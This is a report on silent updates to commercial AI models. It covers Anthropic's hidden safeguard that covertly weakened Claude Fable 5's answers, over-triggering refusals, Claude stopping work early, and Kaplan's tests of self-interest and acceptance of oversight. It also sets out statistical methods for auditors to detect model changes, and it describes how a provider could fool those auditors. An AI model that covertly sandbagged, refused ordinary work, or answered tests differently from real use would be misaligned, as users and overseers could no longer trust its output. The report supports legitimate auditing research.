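Cherny also disputed the audit's main claim, which linked the decline in quality to a change in early March, when Claude Code stopped showing users the model's reasoning. He said the change affected only the display. The audit's own figures support this. It estimated that the typical length of the reasoning had already fallen by about 67 per cent by late February, when all of it was still visible. The estimate was about 560 characters in the first days of March and about 600 once all the reasoning was hidden. If Anthropic had cut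 the reasoning when it hid it, the length should have dropped then.

The analysis also calls for caution because Claude wrote it and had deleted most of the January logs that would have provided a longer baseline. Judging by the percentages, the early period had only about 1,160 edits, compared with nearly 15,000 in the later one. The workload also differed, with one to three sessions running at a time in February and ten or more, spread over ten projects, in early March. A script for detecting Claude's attempts to stop work early recorded 173 after 8 March and none before, but its author wrote it in response to those failures, so the earlier zero is weak evidence that the behaviour was new.

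Even so, the drop in reading is large, and it gave Anthropic a more specific complaint to answer than that Claude seemed worse. According to the postmortem, users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made it possible to find the faults.

### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards for some kinds of request. When a request touched on certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, the user saw a notice and a less capable model answered instead. When a user asked for help developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. The original system card, quoted by Willison (2026), stated that the safeguards for this second kind of request "will not be visible to the user".

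According to the card, Anthropic could intervene by modifying the prompt, applying a small set of additional trained weights, or using steering vectors, which shift the model's internal activity while it writes. Anthropic estimated that the intervention would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. It expected the affected requests to come mostly from fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations, according to the passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

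Unlike the changes in the other incidents, this safeguard was in place from the model's first day. But a user could get Fable 5's full ability on one question and a deliberately weakened answer on the next, under the same name and with no sign of the difference. Anthropic had considered the safeguard's effects. According to its revised *System Card* (2026), it even interviewed Claude models about the design before launch.

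Criticism began within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, described the policy as "secret sabotage" and thought it would strengthen the view that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while holding others back.

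Anthropic had two reasons for the restriction itself. It worried about speeding up developers whose systems might be as dangerous as its own but less well protected, and its terms already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models. It later told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), for *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, that it also did not want to help foreign adversaries catch up in chips and the software that runs them. Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic could legitimately refuse such work, even if part of the motive was commercial, but called the initial secrecy a serious mistake.

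On 10 June, one day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible. In its apps, flagged requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8 with a notice, and API customers would receive a reason for the refusal. The restriction itself stayed in place. In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) was disappointed that the company had not dropped it altogether.

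### Are visible safeguards easier to evade?

Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because making a visible one robust enough takes time. People can probe a visible safeguard, since they see a notice each time it acts, so it has to withstand repeated testing. Anthropic also said it could aim an invisible one more narrowly, which allowed it to release Fable 5 quickly with very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake).

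The system card contains some evidence of this trade-off. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical programming, 20.9 per cent of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safety refusal and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3 per cent, against 88 per cent for Mythos 5, which has the same weights without those safeguards. The visible safeguards evidently caught a good deal of ordinary-looking work, although a benchmark is not typical traffic. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, thought the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy". When the company made the development safeguard visible, it warned that users might see more false positives.

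But visible safeguards can still be strong. Anthropic already used them for cybersecurity and biology, where it was worried about serious attacks, and it judged the cybersecurity ones extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break. Its argument was mainly about the time needed to reach that standard. Nobody has published a test comparing visible and invisible versions of the same safeguard, so the size of the difference in strength is unknown.

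The critics' main reply was about honesty. As Goldman summarises it, people expect a tool either to do what they ask or to tell them it won't. A researcher who gets a refusal can use another model, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it for days or conclude that a good idea doesn't work.

Secrecy also makes Anthropic's claim about false positives hard to check. Users would not know that the safeguard had wrongly flagged their requests, so a lack of complaints would not show that it was accurate. In the Terminal-Bench result, the refusals were visible, so testers could count them and see why Fable 5 scored lower than Mythos 5. With an invisible safeguard, they would have seen only the lower score.

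Anthropic's engineering reason is plausible, but its choice left unsuspecting users with the drawbacks of a faster launch. The company largely agreed, calling the choice "the wrong tradeoff".

### Does a paragraph in a long document count as disclosure?

Anthropic described the safeguard in one paragraph of the 319-page system card. This still counted as disclosure under the stricter definition of a silent update, because the description was public and linked the behaviour to a named model and a date.

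On the day of the release, a reader quoted the paragraph on Hacker News 52 minutes after a discussion of the card opened. Jonathon Ready drew further attention to it, and the next day Willison linked to Ready's post under the title *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. If Anthropic had not disclosed the safeguard in the card, outsiders would have had little chance of finding it and objecting, because it affected few requests and produced answers that merely seemed poor.

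The system card gave journalists and researchers adequate notice that the safeguard existed, but it did much less for the people whose requests were affected. A programmer whose employer pays for Claude may never open a system card, and even someone who had read all 319 pages could not have told which answers the safeguard had weakened. A British newspaper that put an important correction somewhere equally obscure would risk breaching the rule on due prominence.

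Anthropic handled the later edit to the card well. On 11 June it replaced the description of the safeguard and listed the changes in a dated changelog at the front. However, the card no longer contains the original paragraph, so readers who want the exact wording have to rely on copies, including those by Willison and in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

### How long the explanations took

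The delays in the table are only roughly comparable. OpenAI and Anthropic needed time to diagnose the flattery and the caching bug. The companies deliberately introduced the router and the hidden safeguard and could have explained both fully in advance, so a quick reply to angry users deserves less credit. The New York Times took more than twelve hours to add a correction to its Clinton story, although its editors already knew which words they had changed.

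| Change | Took effect | Notice at the time | Reversed or altered | Delay before the company explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24–25 April 2025 | Release note that left out the flattery | 28–29 April | About 5 days for a short post, 8 for the full account |
| ChatGPT safety routing | Not stated | Earlier blog post about "acute distress" | Not reversed | Unknown; 1 day after users' reports |
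| Claude Code: lower effort | 4 March 2026 | Dialog in the product and changelog entry | 7 April | None; 50 days until the postmortem |
| Claude Code: caching bug | 26 March 2026 | None; Anthropic was unaware of the bug | 10 April | 28 days |
| Claude Code: length limit | 16 April 2026 | None in the changelog | 20 April | 7 days |
| Fable 5 hidden safeguard | 9 June 2026 | One paragraph in the system card | Change announced 10 June | 1–2 days for the reason it was hidden |

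## How outsiders can detect that a model has changed

An outsider who sends a model the same questions on a schedule avoids the changes in workload that complicated Laurenzo's audit, but still has to separate real changes in the model from the ordinary variation in its answers.

Statisticians call testing whether a model has changed a two-sample problem. An auditor might collect one set of answers in March and another in April. The null hypothesis is that both sets came from the same distribution, meaning that every possible answer was as likely in April as in March. The auditor calculates a number that grows as the two sets diverge, then works out the probability, called the p-value, that chance alone would produce a number at least that large. If the p-value falls below a threshold chosen in advance, often 5 per cent, the auditor concludes that something changed. A lower threshold gives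 fewer false alarms but misses more real changes.

### Why one answer from each date is not enough

Some of the variation in a model's answers is deliberate. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and normally picks each one at random according to its probability. Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick the most probable token, so the same question should always get the same answer.

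Even at temperature zero, an unchanged model can give different responses to the same prompt. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which the AI company's engineers gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The most common text appeared only 78 times, so two responses picked at random would differ more than nine times out of ten.

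The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server handles several people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. How busy the server is can therefore change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the text may then diverge. When the engineers used software that keeps the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical. That software is slower, and in a separate test on a smaller model it increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. Providers also spread requests across different chips, which adds variation.

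### Comparing sets of completions

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies the two-sample approach to language model APIs. In the main experiments, the auditor asks two sources of a model to continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts and collects an average of ten continuations per extract from each source. The second source can be another company's version of the model or the same API at a later date.

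The auditor then takes pairs of continuations of the same extract and counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. This gives three averages: how similar the March texts are to one another, how similar the April texts are to one another, and how similar the March texts are to the April ones. The distance between the two sets, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is:

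MMD = similarity within March + similarity within April − 2 × similarity between March and April

If nothing has changed, a March text should resemble an April text about as closely as it resembles another March text, and the distance will be close to zero. For example, if the similarities are 0.30 within March, 0.32 within April and 0.25 between them, the distance is 0.12. To test whether 0.12 is large, the auditor mixes all the texts for each extract, randomly splits them into two groups and recalculates the distance, then repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of these shuffles that give a distance of at least 0.12.

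Counting only identical texts works badly with small samples, because long texts rarely repeat. Counting matches by position avoids this problem, although one extra word near the start pushes everything after it out of line. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, the position-based test detected quantized and watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4 per cent. (Watermarking leaves a hidden statistical pattern in the text.) The test was much less successful at detecting the mildest form of quantization, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

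The test also detected further training on a subject its prompts didn't cover. After Gao and colleagues trained a small model on programming examples for 42 steps, the test detected the change from the model's continuations of Wikipedia extracts more than half the time. This is useful for auditors, who rarely know which subject a provider has been working on.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model served by one provider) from nine companies that served four of Meta's Llama models. Because Meta publishes the weights, the researchers could compare each endpoint with their own copy of the model. They found that 11 endpoints differed from Meta's versions, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints passed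 every test. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI and disclosed the interest. The team published its code and a dataset of completions.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* proposes another method that relies on a genuine local copy. Neither comparison is possible for a closed model such as GPT-6, so the auditor can only compare the provider's current answers with its earlier ones. This requires regular testing, which becomes expensive when each test needs hundreds of completions.

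### Tracking log probabilities

Before a model picks a token, it gives every possible token a probability. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities, called log probabilities or logprobs. A single answer shows only which token the model picked, but logprobs also show how likely some of the others were.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) found that auditors can detect many changes by sending the single letter "x" and requesting one token. This works because training usually alters all of a model's weights, which slightly changes its output probabilities even for prompts unrelated to what the provider changed. Longer prompts improved detection by only about one percentage point.

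The logprobs also vary between identical requests, so the auditor sends the letter several times on each date. APIs return only the top 5 to 20 tokens, and a token may appear in some replies but not others. Where one is missing, the auditor fills the gap with the lowest logprob in that reply, since the true value cannot be higher. The auditor then averages the logprobs for each token on each date and calculates the statistic S:

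S = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

a₁ is the first token's average logprob on the first date, b₁ is its average on the second, and n is the number of tokens. S is therefore the average size of the change in a token's logprob, whether up or down.

The following numbers are invented. The auditor sends "x" four times in March and four times in April, and the API returns logprobs for three tokens.

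| Token | March readings | March average | April readings | April average | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "=" | −1.0, −1.1, −0.9, −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.3, −1.2, −1.4, −1.3 | −1.3 | 0.3 |
| "The" | −2.0, −1.9, −2.1, −2.0 | −2.0 | −1.6, −1.7, −1.5, −1.6 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| "I" | −3.0, −3.1, −2.9, −3.0 | −3.0 | −3.5, −3.4, −3.6, −3.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 |

S is (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.4. To find the p-value, the auditor ignores the dates and divides the eight replies into two groups of four in all 70 possible ways. For example, putting the first two replies from each month in one group and the last two from each month in the other gives an S of zero. Only the true division and the same division with the groups swapped give 0.4. The p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, so the auditor would report a change at the 5 per cent threshold. With larger samples there are too many divisions to try them all,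 so the auditor uses a random selection.

Three replies from each month would have been too few. Six replies can be divided evenly between the two months in only 20 ways, so the p-value could not have fallen below 2/20, or 0.10, however much the logprobs had changed.

### The test on 290 altered models

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues took five small open models and made 58 altered versions of each, 290 in all. They trained some on 1 to 512 conversations, removed weights from others and added random noise to the rest. They also compared each original model with itself 1,000 times to measure how much apparent change was due to chance.

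Each method's score was its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a comparison with an altered model produces a larger difference than a null test does. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The other methods tested were model equality testing and a multiple-choice quiz of 100 algebra questions.

| Method | AUC | 95% confidence interval | Cost per endpoint per year |
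|---|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Algebra quiz | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for logprob tracking and the quiz overlap considerably, so the difference in their overall scores may be partly due to chance. But their costs differ enormously, and logprob tracking was clearly better at detecting the smallest changes. It reliably detected the removal of about one weight in a thousand, compared with about one in sixteen for the quiz and about half for model equality testing. Model equality testing looks weak here partly because many of these alterations are much smaller than those Gao and colleagues studied. The largest model had only eight billion parameters, so the scores may not carry over exactly to commercial models.

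The figure of $0.14 a year assumes GPT-4.1's prices and one request an hour. Each test in this benchmark compares ten replies with ten others, so an auditor spending that amount would need ten hours to collect each new sample.

All three methods often missed changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the originals alone. In one of the models, 256 steps of LoRA changed the weights by about as much as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. A provider could therefore adjust a model's tone with light LoRA training and go unnoticed.

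### What hourly monitoring found

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025, collecting over 1.7 million replies. The usual 5 per cent threshold would be useless for so many comparisons, because one test per hour over about 375,000 total hours of monitoring across all endpoints would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms even if no provider had changed anything.

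They set a much stricter rule. Every hour they compared the latest 24 replies with the previous 24, and reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means a typical token had become about 2.7 times more or less likely. They would not have reported the hypothetical April change, which had an S of 0.4.

Even with this rule, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of these appeared on both the free and paid versions of the same model, so the number of separate events is slightly smaller. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 per endpoint per year, followed by Lambda at 1.9. They found no suspected changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

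Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. This is partly because most of the endpoints served such models. If the closed models were the ones served by OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure, as the published counts suggest, open-weight endpoints changed about 1.1 times a year and closed ones about 0.3 times. The rate for closed endpoints is based on only three changes, but the gap is plausible because the host of an open model still chooses the hardware, software and numerical precision. People who pick an open model for its stability may not realise how much the host can change.

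In June and July 2025, the researchers asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. These replies neither confirm nor rule out any particular change, so all 37 remain suspected.

OpenAI's clean record seems to conflict with another set of measurements. OpenAI's API can return a code called system_fingerprint, which is meant to identify the configuration that produced a reply. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, analysed 69,600 observations of this code under six model names over two months. None of the names, including dated snapshots, was stable enough to identify a single system. Both results can be right, because they may cover different periods and OpenAI could often alter its servers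 without changing the logprobs enough for such a strict test to detect.

The logprob record also includes gpt-4o-2024-08-06, the snapshot that gave puzzling results in May and June 2026. No change was detected in it between June and December 2025, but the published record ends there, too early to help explain those results.

### Watching inputs on which the model is undecided

Most APIs return only text. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for such APIs called B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking). It uses prompts for which two or more tokens are practically tied as the model's first choice.

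Suppose a model's next word will be either "red" or "blue", and the temperature is zero. If "red" is much more likely, the model will answer "red" every time, and probably still will after a small change to its weights. If the two are tied, rounding on the server determines the answer, so repeated requests return a mixture of both. A tiny change to the weights can then make "red" more likely, and "blue" stops appearing. It has been proved more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, small changes become almost impossible to detect on a prompt with one clearly most likely next word, but increasingly easy to detect on nearly every prompt with a tie.

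Exact ties should almost never happen in theory. They are common in practice, probably because computers round the scores and servers add noise.

B3IT has three steps:

1. The auditor sends many very short prompts to the model, three times each at temperature zero, and keeps five that produce more than one answer.
2. The auditor sends each of the five another 50 times to record which tokens appear and how often.
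3. At each later check, the auditor sends each prompt three times and compares the answers with that record.

In its simplest form, the method reports a change whenever a token appears in one set but not the other. With only three replies, this would often raise false alarms. If "red" and "blue" are equally likely, all three replies will be the same a quarter of the time, so with five such prompts, about three checks in four would raise an alarm on an unchanged model. In their experiments, the researchers instead measured how much the token frequencies had changed, averaged over the five prompts. When monitoring real endpoints, they counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

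On altered versions of nine small models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. Its closest text-only rival, model equality testing at temperature zero, reached 0.88 but cost $67. B3IT's price compares better with that of logprob tracking than the headline figures suggest, because the $2.20 covers 15 requests an hour, enough for a complete check, while ten logprob requests an hour would cost about $1.40.

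The researchers found suitable prompts on 73 to 78 per cent of 131 inexpensive endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. In a separate trial, they checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matches an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model twice its size. This match confirms that the method detects real substitutions. Because the provider had documented the change, it also shows that an alarm alone is not evidence of a silent update.

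### Using the same prompts for every model

B3IT's prompts suit only the model for which the auditor found them, so the auditor may have to search for new ones after a confirmed change. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, which uses the same prompts for every endpoint. It collects 800 short replies at a time, converts them into lists of numbers for comparison, and adds up the evidence from successive checks. In trials with hourly checks, it detected a new model, a new version, different server software and quantization at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

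In December 2025, Stability Monitor reported a change at Parasail, a company that hosts open models. Parasail's staff confirmed that a machine had failed and they had switched to another hardware provider. Parasail was more forthcoming than Lambda or Nebius, and its explanation shows that an alarm can have an ordinary cause.

In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar approach on 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They asked each model to choose from a short list of options, such as letters, numbers or colours. Even when told to choose at random, models pick some options more often than others, and this pattern differs between models. With five such questions and 50 replies to each, the test gave strong evidence of a difference in nearly all of the 240 pairings of a claimed model with a substitute. They estimated audit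 costs for four models, which ranged from $0.003 to $0.048 per audit.

Miao and colleagues designed the test to catch resellers who substitute a cheaper model, but an auditor could also use it to compare a model's current answers with its earlier ones. A drawback for both uses is that, for some models, a minor change to the system prompt or settings was enough to raise an alarm even though the model had not changed. This would be a false alarm in a reseller investigation, though someone looking for silent updates might want to know about such changes.

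### Changes that these tests miss

Logprob tracking works only on endpoints that return logprobs. On OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23 per cent) did so. Providers can also make access harder. Within a single hour on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, although its own API still accepted them. The researchers did not report a reason.

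B3IT is harder to use with newer models. It needs the first token the model writes, which the auditor cannot see if the provider hides the model's reasoning. It also needs a temperature at or near zero, which rules out GPT-6 Astra and the latest version of Anthropic's API.

Chat applications are a larger gap, because these tests send hundreds or thousands of identical requests through an API, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. An API monitor can also show no change when the application has changed. It would probably have missed the change that Scarso and colleagues found on Grok's website in autumn 2025.

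Some changes affect only certain requests. The letter "x" is not an emotional message, so it would not trigger a safety router like ChatGPT's, nor would it have triggered Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard. The first token can also stay the same when a provider makes answers shorter. Faults that affect only a fraction of requests are also harder to detect. In 2025, infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone identified them, and at their worst affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

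A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the test prompts and send them to the old model. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a subtler method, tuning the new system to give the old answers to auditors' usual questions. Chauvin and colleagues reply that such tricks risk leaving inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being caught using them would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. An auditor can make evasion harder by keeping some prompts private and replacing them regularly. None of the field studies reports a provider evading tests in these ways, but they were not designed to detect it.

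### What to do after an alarm

An alarm shows that the distribution of answers changed, but not why. New weights, a new system prompt or a new type of chip can each trigger an alarm. In one case at the host Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. This was probably a superficial change in how the software divides text into tokens, and users may not have noticed it.

The size of the measured difference is only a rough guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues found that the distances they measured between models accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in accuracy differences on a programming test. One reason the figure is not higher is that two models can fail the same task in different ways. An auditor therefore cannot tell from the size of the distance whether a model got worse.

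The date of the alarm is more useful, because the auditor can check the provider's release notes for a matching entry and, if there is none, ask the provider. The auditor can also ask the model a larger set of questions to measure the direction of any shift in values or framing.

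## How to measure a shift in values or framing

A detection test can show that a model's answers changed around a certain date. To find out which way they shifted, an auditor needs questions whose answers reveal a value or a habit of framing, and a consistent way to score those answers. Asking the model whether it has changed doesn't help because, as Kaplan points out, its description of itself comes from the same weights that may have changed.

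### Building the test

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model refuses harmful requests less often in April than in March. The auditor starts with a battery, a set of questions about a single disposition, and decides in advance how to classify the possible answers. The questions should leave room for the refusal rate to rise or fall, because if the model already refuses 99 per cent of them, the test can hardly show it becoming stricter.

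Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question in two of his three batteries, so that a result would not depend on one choice of words. Six paraphrases give less information than six separate questions, because a model tends to answer them alike. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found the same problem in a reading test with several questions about each passage. Treating those questions as independent made the standard error, a measure of how far chance could move the average, about a third of its proper size.

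The auditor then asks each version every question several times. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero, although doing so would save money. At temperature zero, the model nearly always refuses a request that it would otherwise refuse 55 per cent of the time, and nearly always complies with one that it would otherwise refuse 45 per cent of the time. A fall from 55 to 45 per cent would therefore look like a complete reversal, while a fall from 95 to 60 per cent would not show up. B3IT uses this effect to detect changes, but the effect makes their size impossible to measure.

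Another language model usually scores the answers, and the same model must score both versions. Kaplan's scorer gave the same label 98.5 per cent of the time when it read the same answers twice. It accounted for 2 to 16 per cent of the noise in his comparisons, and most of the rest came from randomness in the tested models. Adding questions therefore improves precision more than finding a better scorer.

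To compare the versions, the auditor subtracts each request's March result from its April result and averages the differences. This paired comparison removes much of the noise that comes from some requests being easier to refuse than others.

A null test shows how much difference to expect when nothing has changed. Kaplan ran every battery twice on each of 40 model configurations. On one battery, two runs of the same configuration typically differed by about three percentage points. Without the null test, an auditor could easily mistake a difference of that size for the effect of an update.

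Finally, the auditor should state the smallest shift that the test could reliably detect, because a finding of no change means little if the test would probably have missed a change of 15 points. This threshold is conventionally set at 2.8 standard errors, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift of that size and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm.

### How many questions a five-point change requires

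Miller gives a formula for the number of questions, n. With the usual convention, and the same number of answers from each version, it becomes:

n = 2.8² × (C + A/k + B/k) / d²

Here d is the change to detect and k is the number of times the auditor asks each version each question. A and B measure how much the old and new versions' answers to a single question vary between attempts. C measures how much the true change differs between questions.

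Suppose the refusal rate falls from 80 per cent in March to 75 per cent in April, so d is 0.05. The auditor cannot pair the results if they use different questions each month and ask each one once. The variance of a yes-or-no result is p(1 − p), where p is the refusal rate, which gives 0.16 for March and 0.1875 for April. Their sum, 0.3475, replaces the bracket in the formula, so n is 7.84 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 questions each month.

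Suppose the auditor asks the same questions in both months, and earlier data suggest that A is 0.08, B is 0.09 and C is 0.01. The bracketed term then falls to 0.18 and n falls to about 565. If the auditor also asks each question ten times, the bracketed term falls to 0.027 and n falls to about 85.

| Design | Questions | Answers from each version |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions each month, asked once | 1,090 | 1,090 |
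| Same questions, asked once | 565 | 565 |
| Same questions, asked ten times | 85 | 850 |

Asking each question ten times requires more answers than asking it once, but answers are easy to collect, while good questions take time to write and check. Even with unlimited answers, the auditor in this example would still need 32 questions, because a change may affect some requests more than others. However, Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that someone who cares only about one particular set of questions can ignore the uncertainty this variation causes. An auditor who did so could say that the model now refuses these 32 requests less often, but not that it refuses harmful requests in general less often.

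Kaplan's results show that small test batteries can miss sizeable changes. He ran 35 harmful requests from a standard benchmark twice on each model. The smallest change he could reliably detect was 11 to 23 points, depending on the model and its settings. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions, so detecting a five-point change would have taken roughly 170 to 760 of these requests. For his paraphrased questions about self-interest, he estimates that 50 to 140 questions would be needed on the noisier models.

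Published comparisons often lack such calculations. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for doing these calculations, re-analysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the differences between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant.

### Testing the method on known changes

Kaplan checked his method by changing models himself. He fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions. One version of the training data had only correct answers. In others, he replaced between 1 and 100 per cent of them with subtly harmful advice. He kept the amount of training the same, so he could measure how the models' behaviour changed as the harmful share rose.

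One researcher compared each altered model with a control trained only on correct advice, because any fine-tuning can change behaviour. Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on the correct advice alone. Outsiders have no such control when a company updates a model, so they can measure how much its behaviour changed but not which part of the training caused the change.

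Kaplan's three sets of tests covered self-interest (whether the model turns down resources or powers that its task doesn't require), acceptance of human oversight, and refusal of harmful requests. With reasoning on, Qwen gave the desired answer to 97 per cent of the self-interest questions after training on correct advice, and to 84.5 per cent after training on harmful advice. Its acceptance of oversight fell by less than three points, which was within the noise.

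An average over many dispositions can hide a shift in some of them, as it did in Kaplan's preliminary run. The overall score for seven dimensions fell by only 2.6 points, which could easily have been chance. But self-interest worsened by about 18 points and acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the oversight result was borderline.

The preliminary run also shows the opposite danger. If an auditor reports only the two of seven scores that moved most, chance has probably exaggerated both. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for those two dimensions. With the new questions, the self-interest shift shrank to 12 points and the oversight shift mostly disappeared. An auditor should choose the dimensions in advance and report all of them, or confirm any surprising result with new questions.

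### Testing with reasoning on and off

Reasoning concealed a large effect in these experiments. When three-quarters of the medical advice was harmful, Qwen's self-interest score was 1.2 points below the control with reasoning on and 30 points below it with reasoning off. Its answers to new medical questions were harmful 2 per cent of the time with reasoning on and 42 per cent of the time with it off.

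In a separate experiment, allowing just 256 tokens of reasoning, a few sentences, reduced the measured shift from 21 points to 5. The model did not seem to be covering up harmful plans, since less than 2 per cent of replies contained harmful reasoning followed by a good answer. Reasoning may have hidden the shift because the training examples contained none, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning also pushed every version towards a perfect score, which left less room for differences, but this can't explain a gap of 30 points.

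Where a provider allows it, an auditor should test a model with reasoning both on and off. How the auditor handles unfinished answers also matters. In his main experiments, Kaplan discarded replies that ran out of tokens and asked again, and his later results suggest that this hid part of the shift. Nobody yet knows whether reasoning also hides changes in large commercial models, since both of his models had fewer than ten billion parameters.

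### Objections to political questionnaires

Political values are harder to test than refusals because there is no agreed right answer. Many researchers use existing questionnaires, especially the Political Compass, an online quiz of 62 statements that places people on an economic and a social axis. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) warns that nobody has validated it scientifically and that its scoring rules are not public. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) reports a nearly exact reconstruction of the scoring, which makes the secrecy less of a problem. But the quiz still has a Western focus and limited coverage of current issues.

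Forced-choice tests can also give misleading results. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked nine models to vote yes or no in 48 real Swiss referendums. Grok 4.20 voted no in 94 per cent of them and Mistral Large in 83 per cent, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. If the test had contained only progressive proposals, this aversion to change would have looked like conservatism. Barmettler left Gemini 3.1 Pro out of the analysis because it refused to answer 98 per cent of the questions in the main condition. In a test for silent updates, leaving out refusals could hide the change the auditor is looking for. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of the Swedish election, more sensibly counts refusal as one of the possible responses.

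Small changes in wording can also change a model's position. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) asked models matched questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". The choice of term reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2 per cent for closed ones. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that official versions of the same questionnaire in different languages may not be equivalent, so a difference between languages may come from the translation rather than the model.

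A model's answers also depend on who it infers is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put American survey questions to six models. With no information about the person asking, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70 to 77 per cent of the most partisan questions. When the person claimed to be a conservative Republican, this fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. An update that only reduced a model's sycophancy could therefore change its questionnaire score, and an auditor might report a change in its politics. Repeating the questions with several stated identities would help to distinguish a change in sycophancy from a change in politics.

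Results also depend on the questionnaire. The models Barmettler tested agreed most with left-wing parties on Smartvote, a Swiss questionnaire that matches voters with candidates, but with centrist parties in the referendums. A model's position on one did not predict its position on the other, although with only eight models this is weak evidence. The format probably explains part of the difference, because Smartvote offers four possible answers and a referendum only two. Some models may also have remembered the referendum results. GPT-5.4 chose the winning side in 97.9 per cent of the votes.

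These objections weaken claims about where a model stands more than they weaken comparisons between two versions of it. If the auditor keeps the wording, language, format and stated identity fixed, the same distortions affect both versions. Barmettler cites an analysis in which the choice of model explained over 90 per cent of the variation in Political Compass scores, and phrasing explained less than 2 per cent. But a shift that appears on only one questionnaire may be specific to that questionnaire, so an auditor should confirm it on another before calling it a change in values.

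### Measuring framing in open answers

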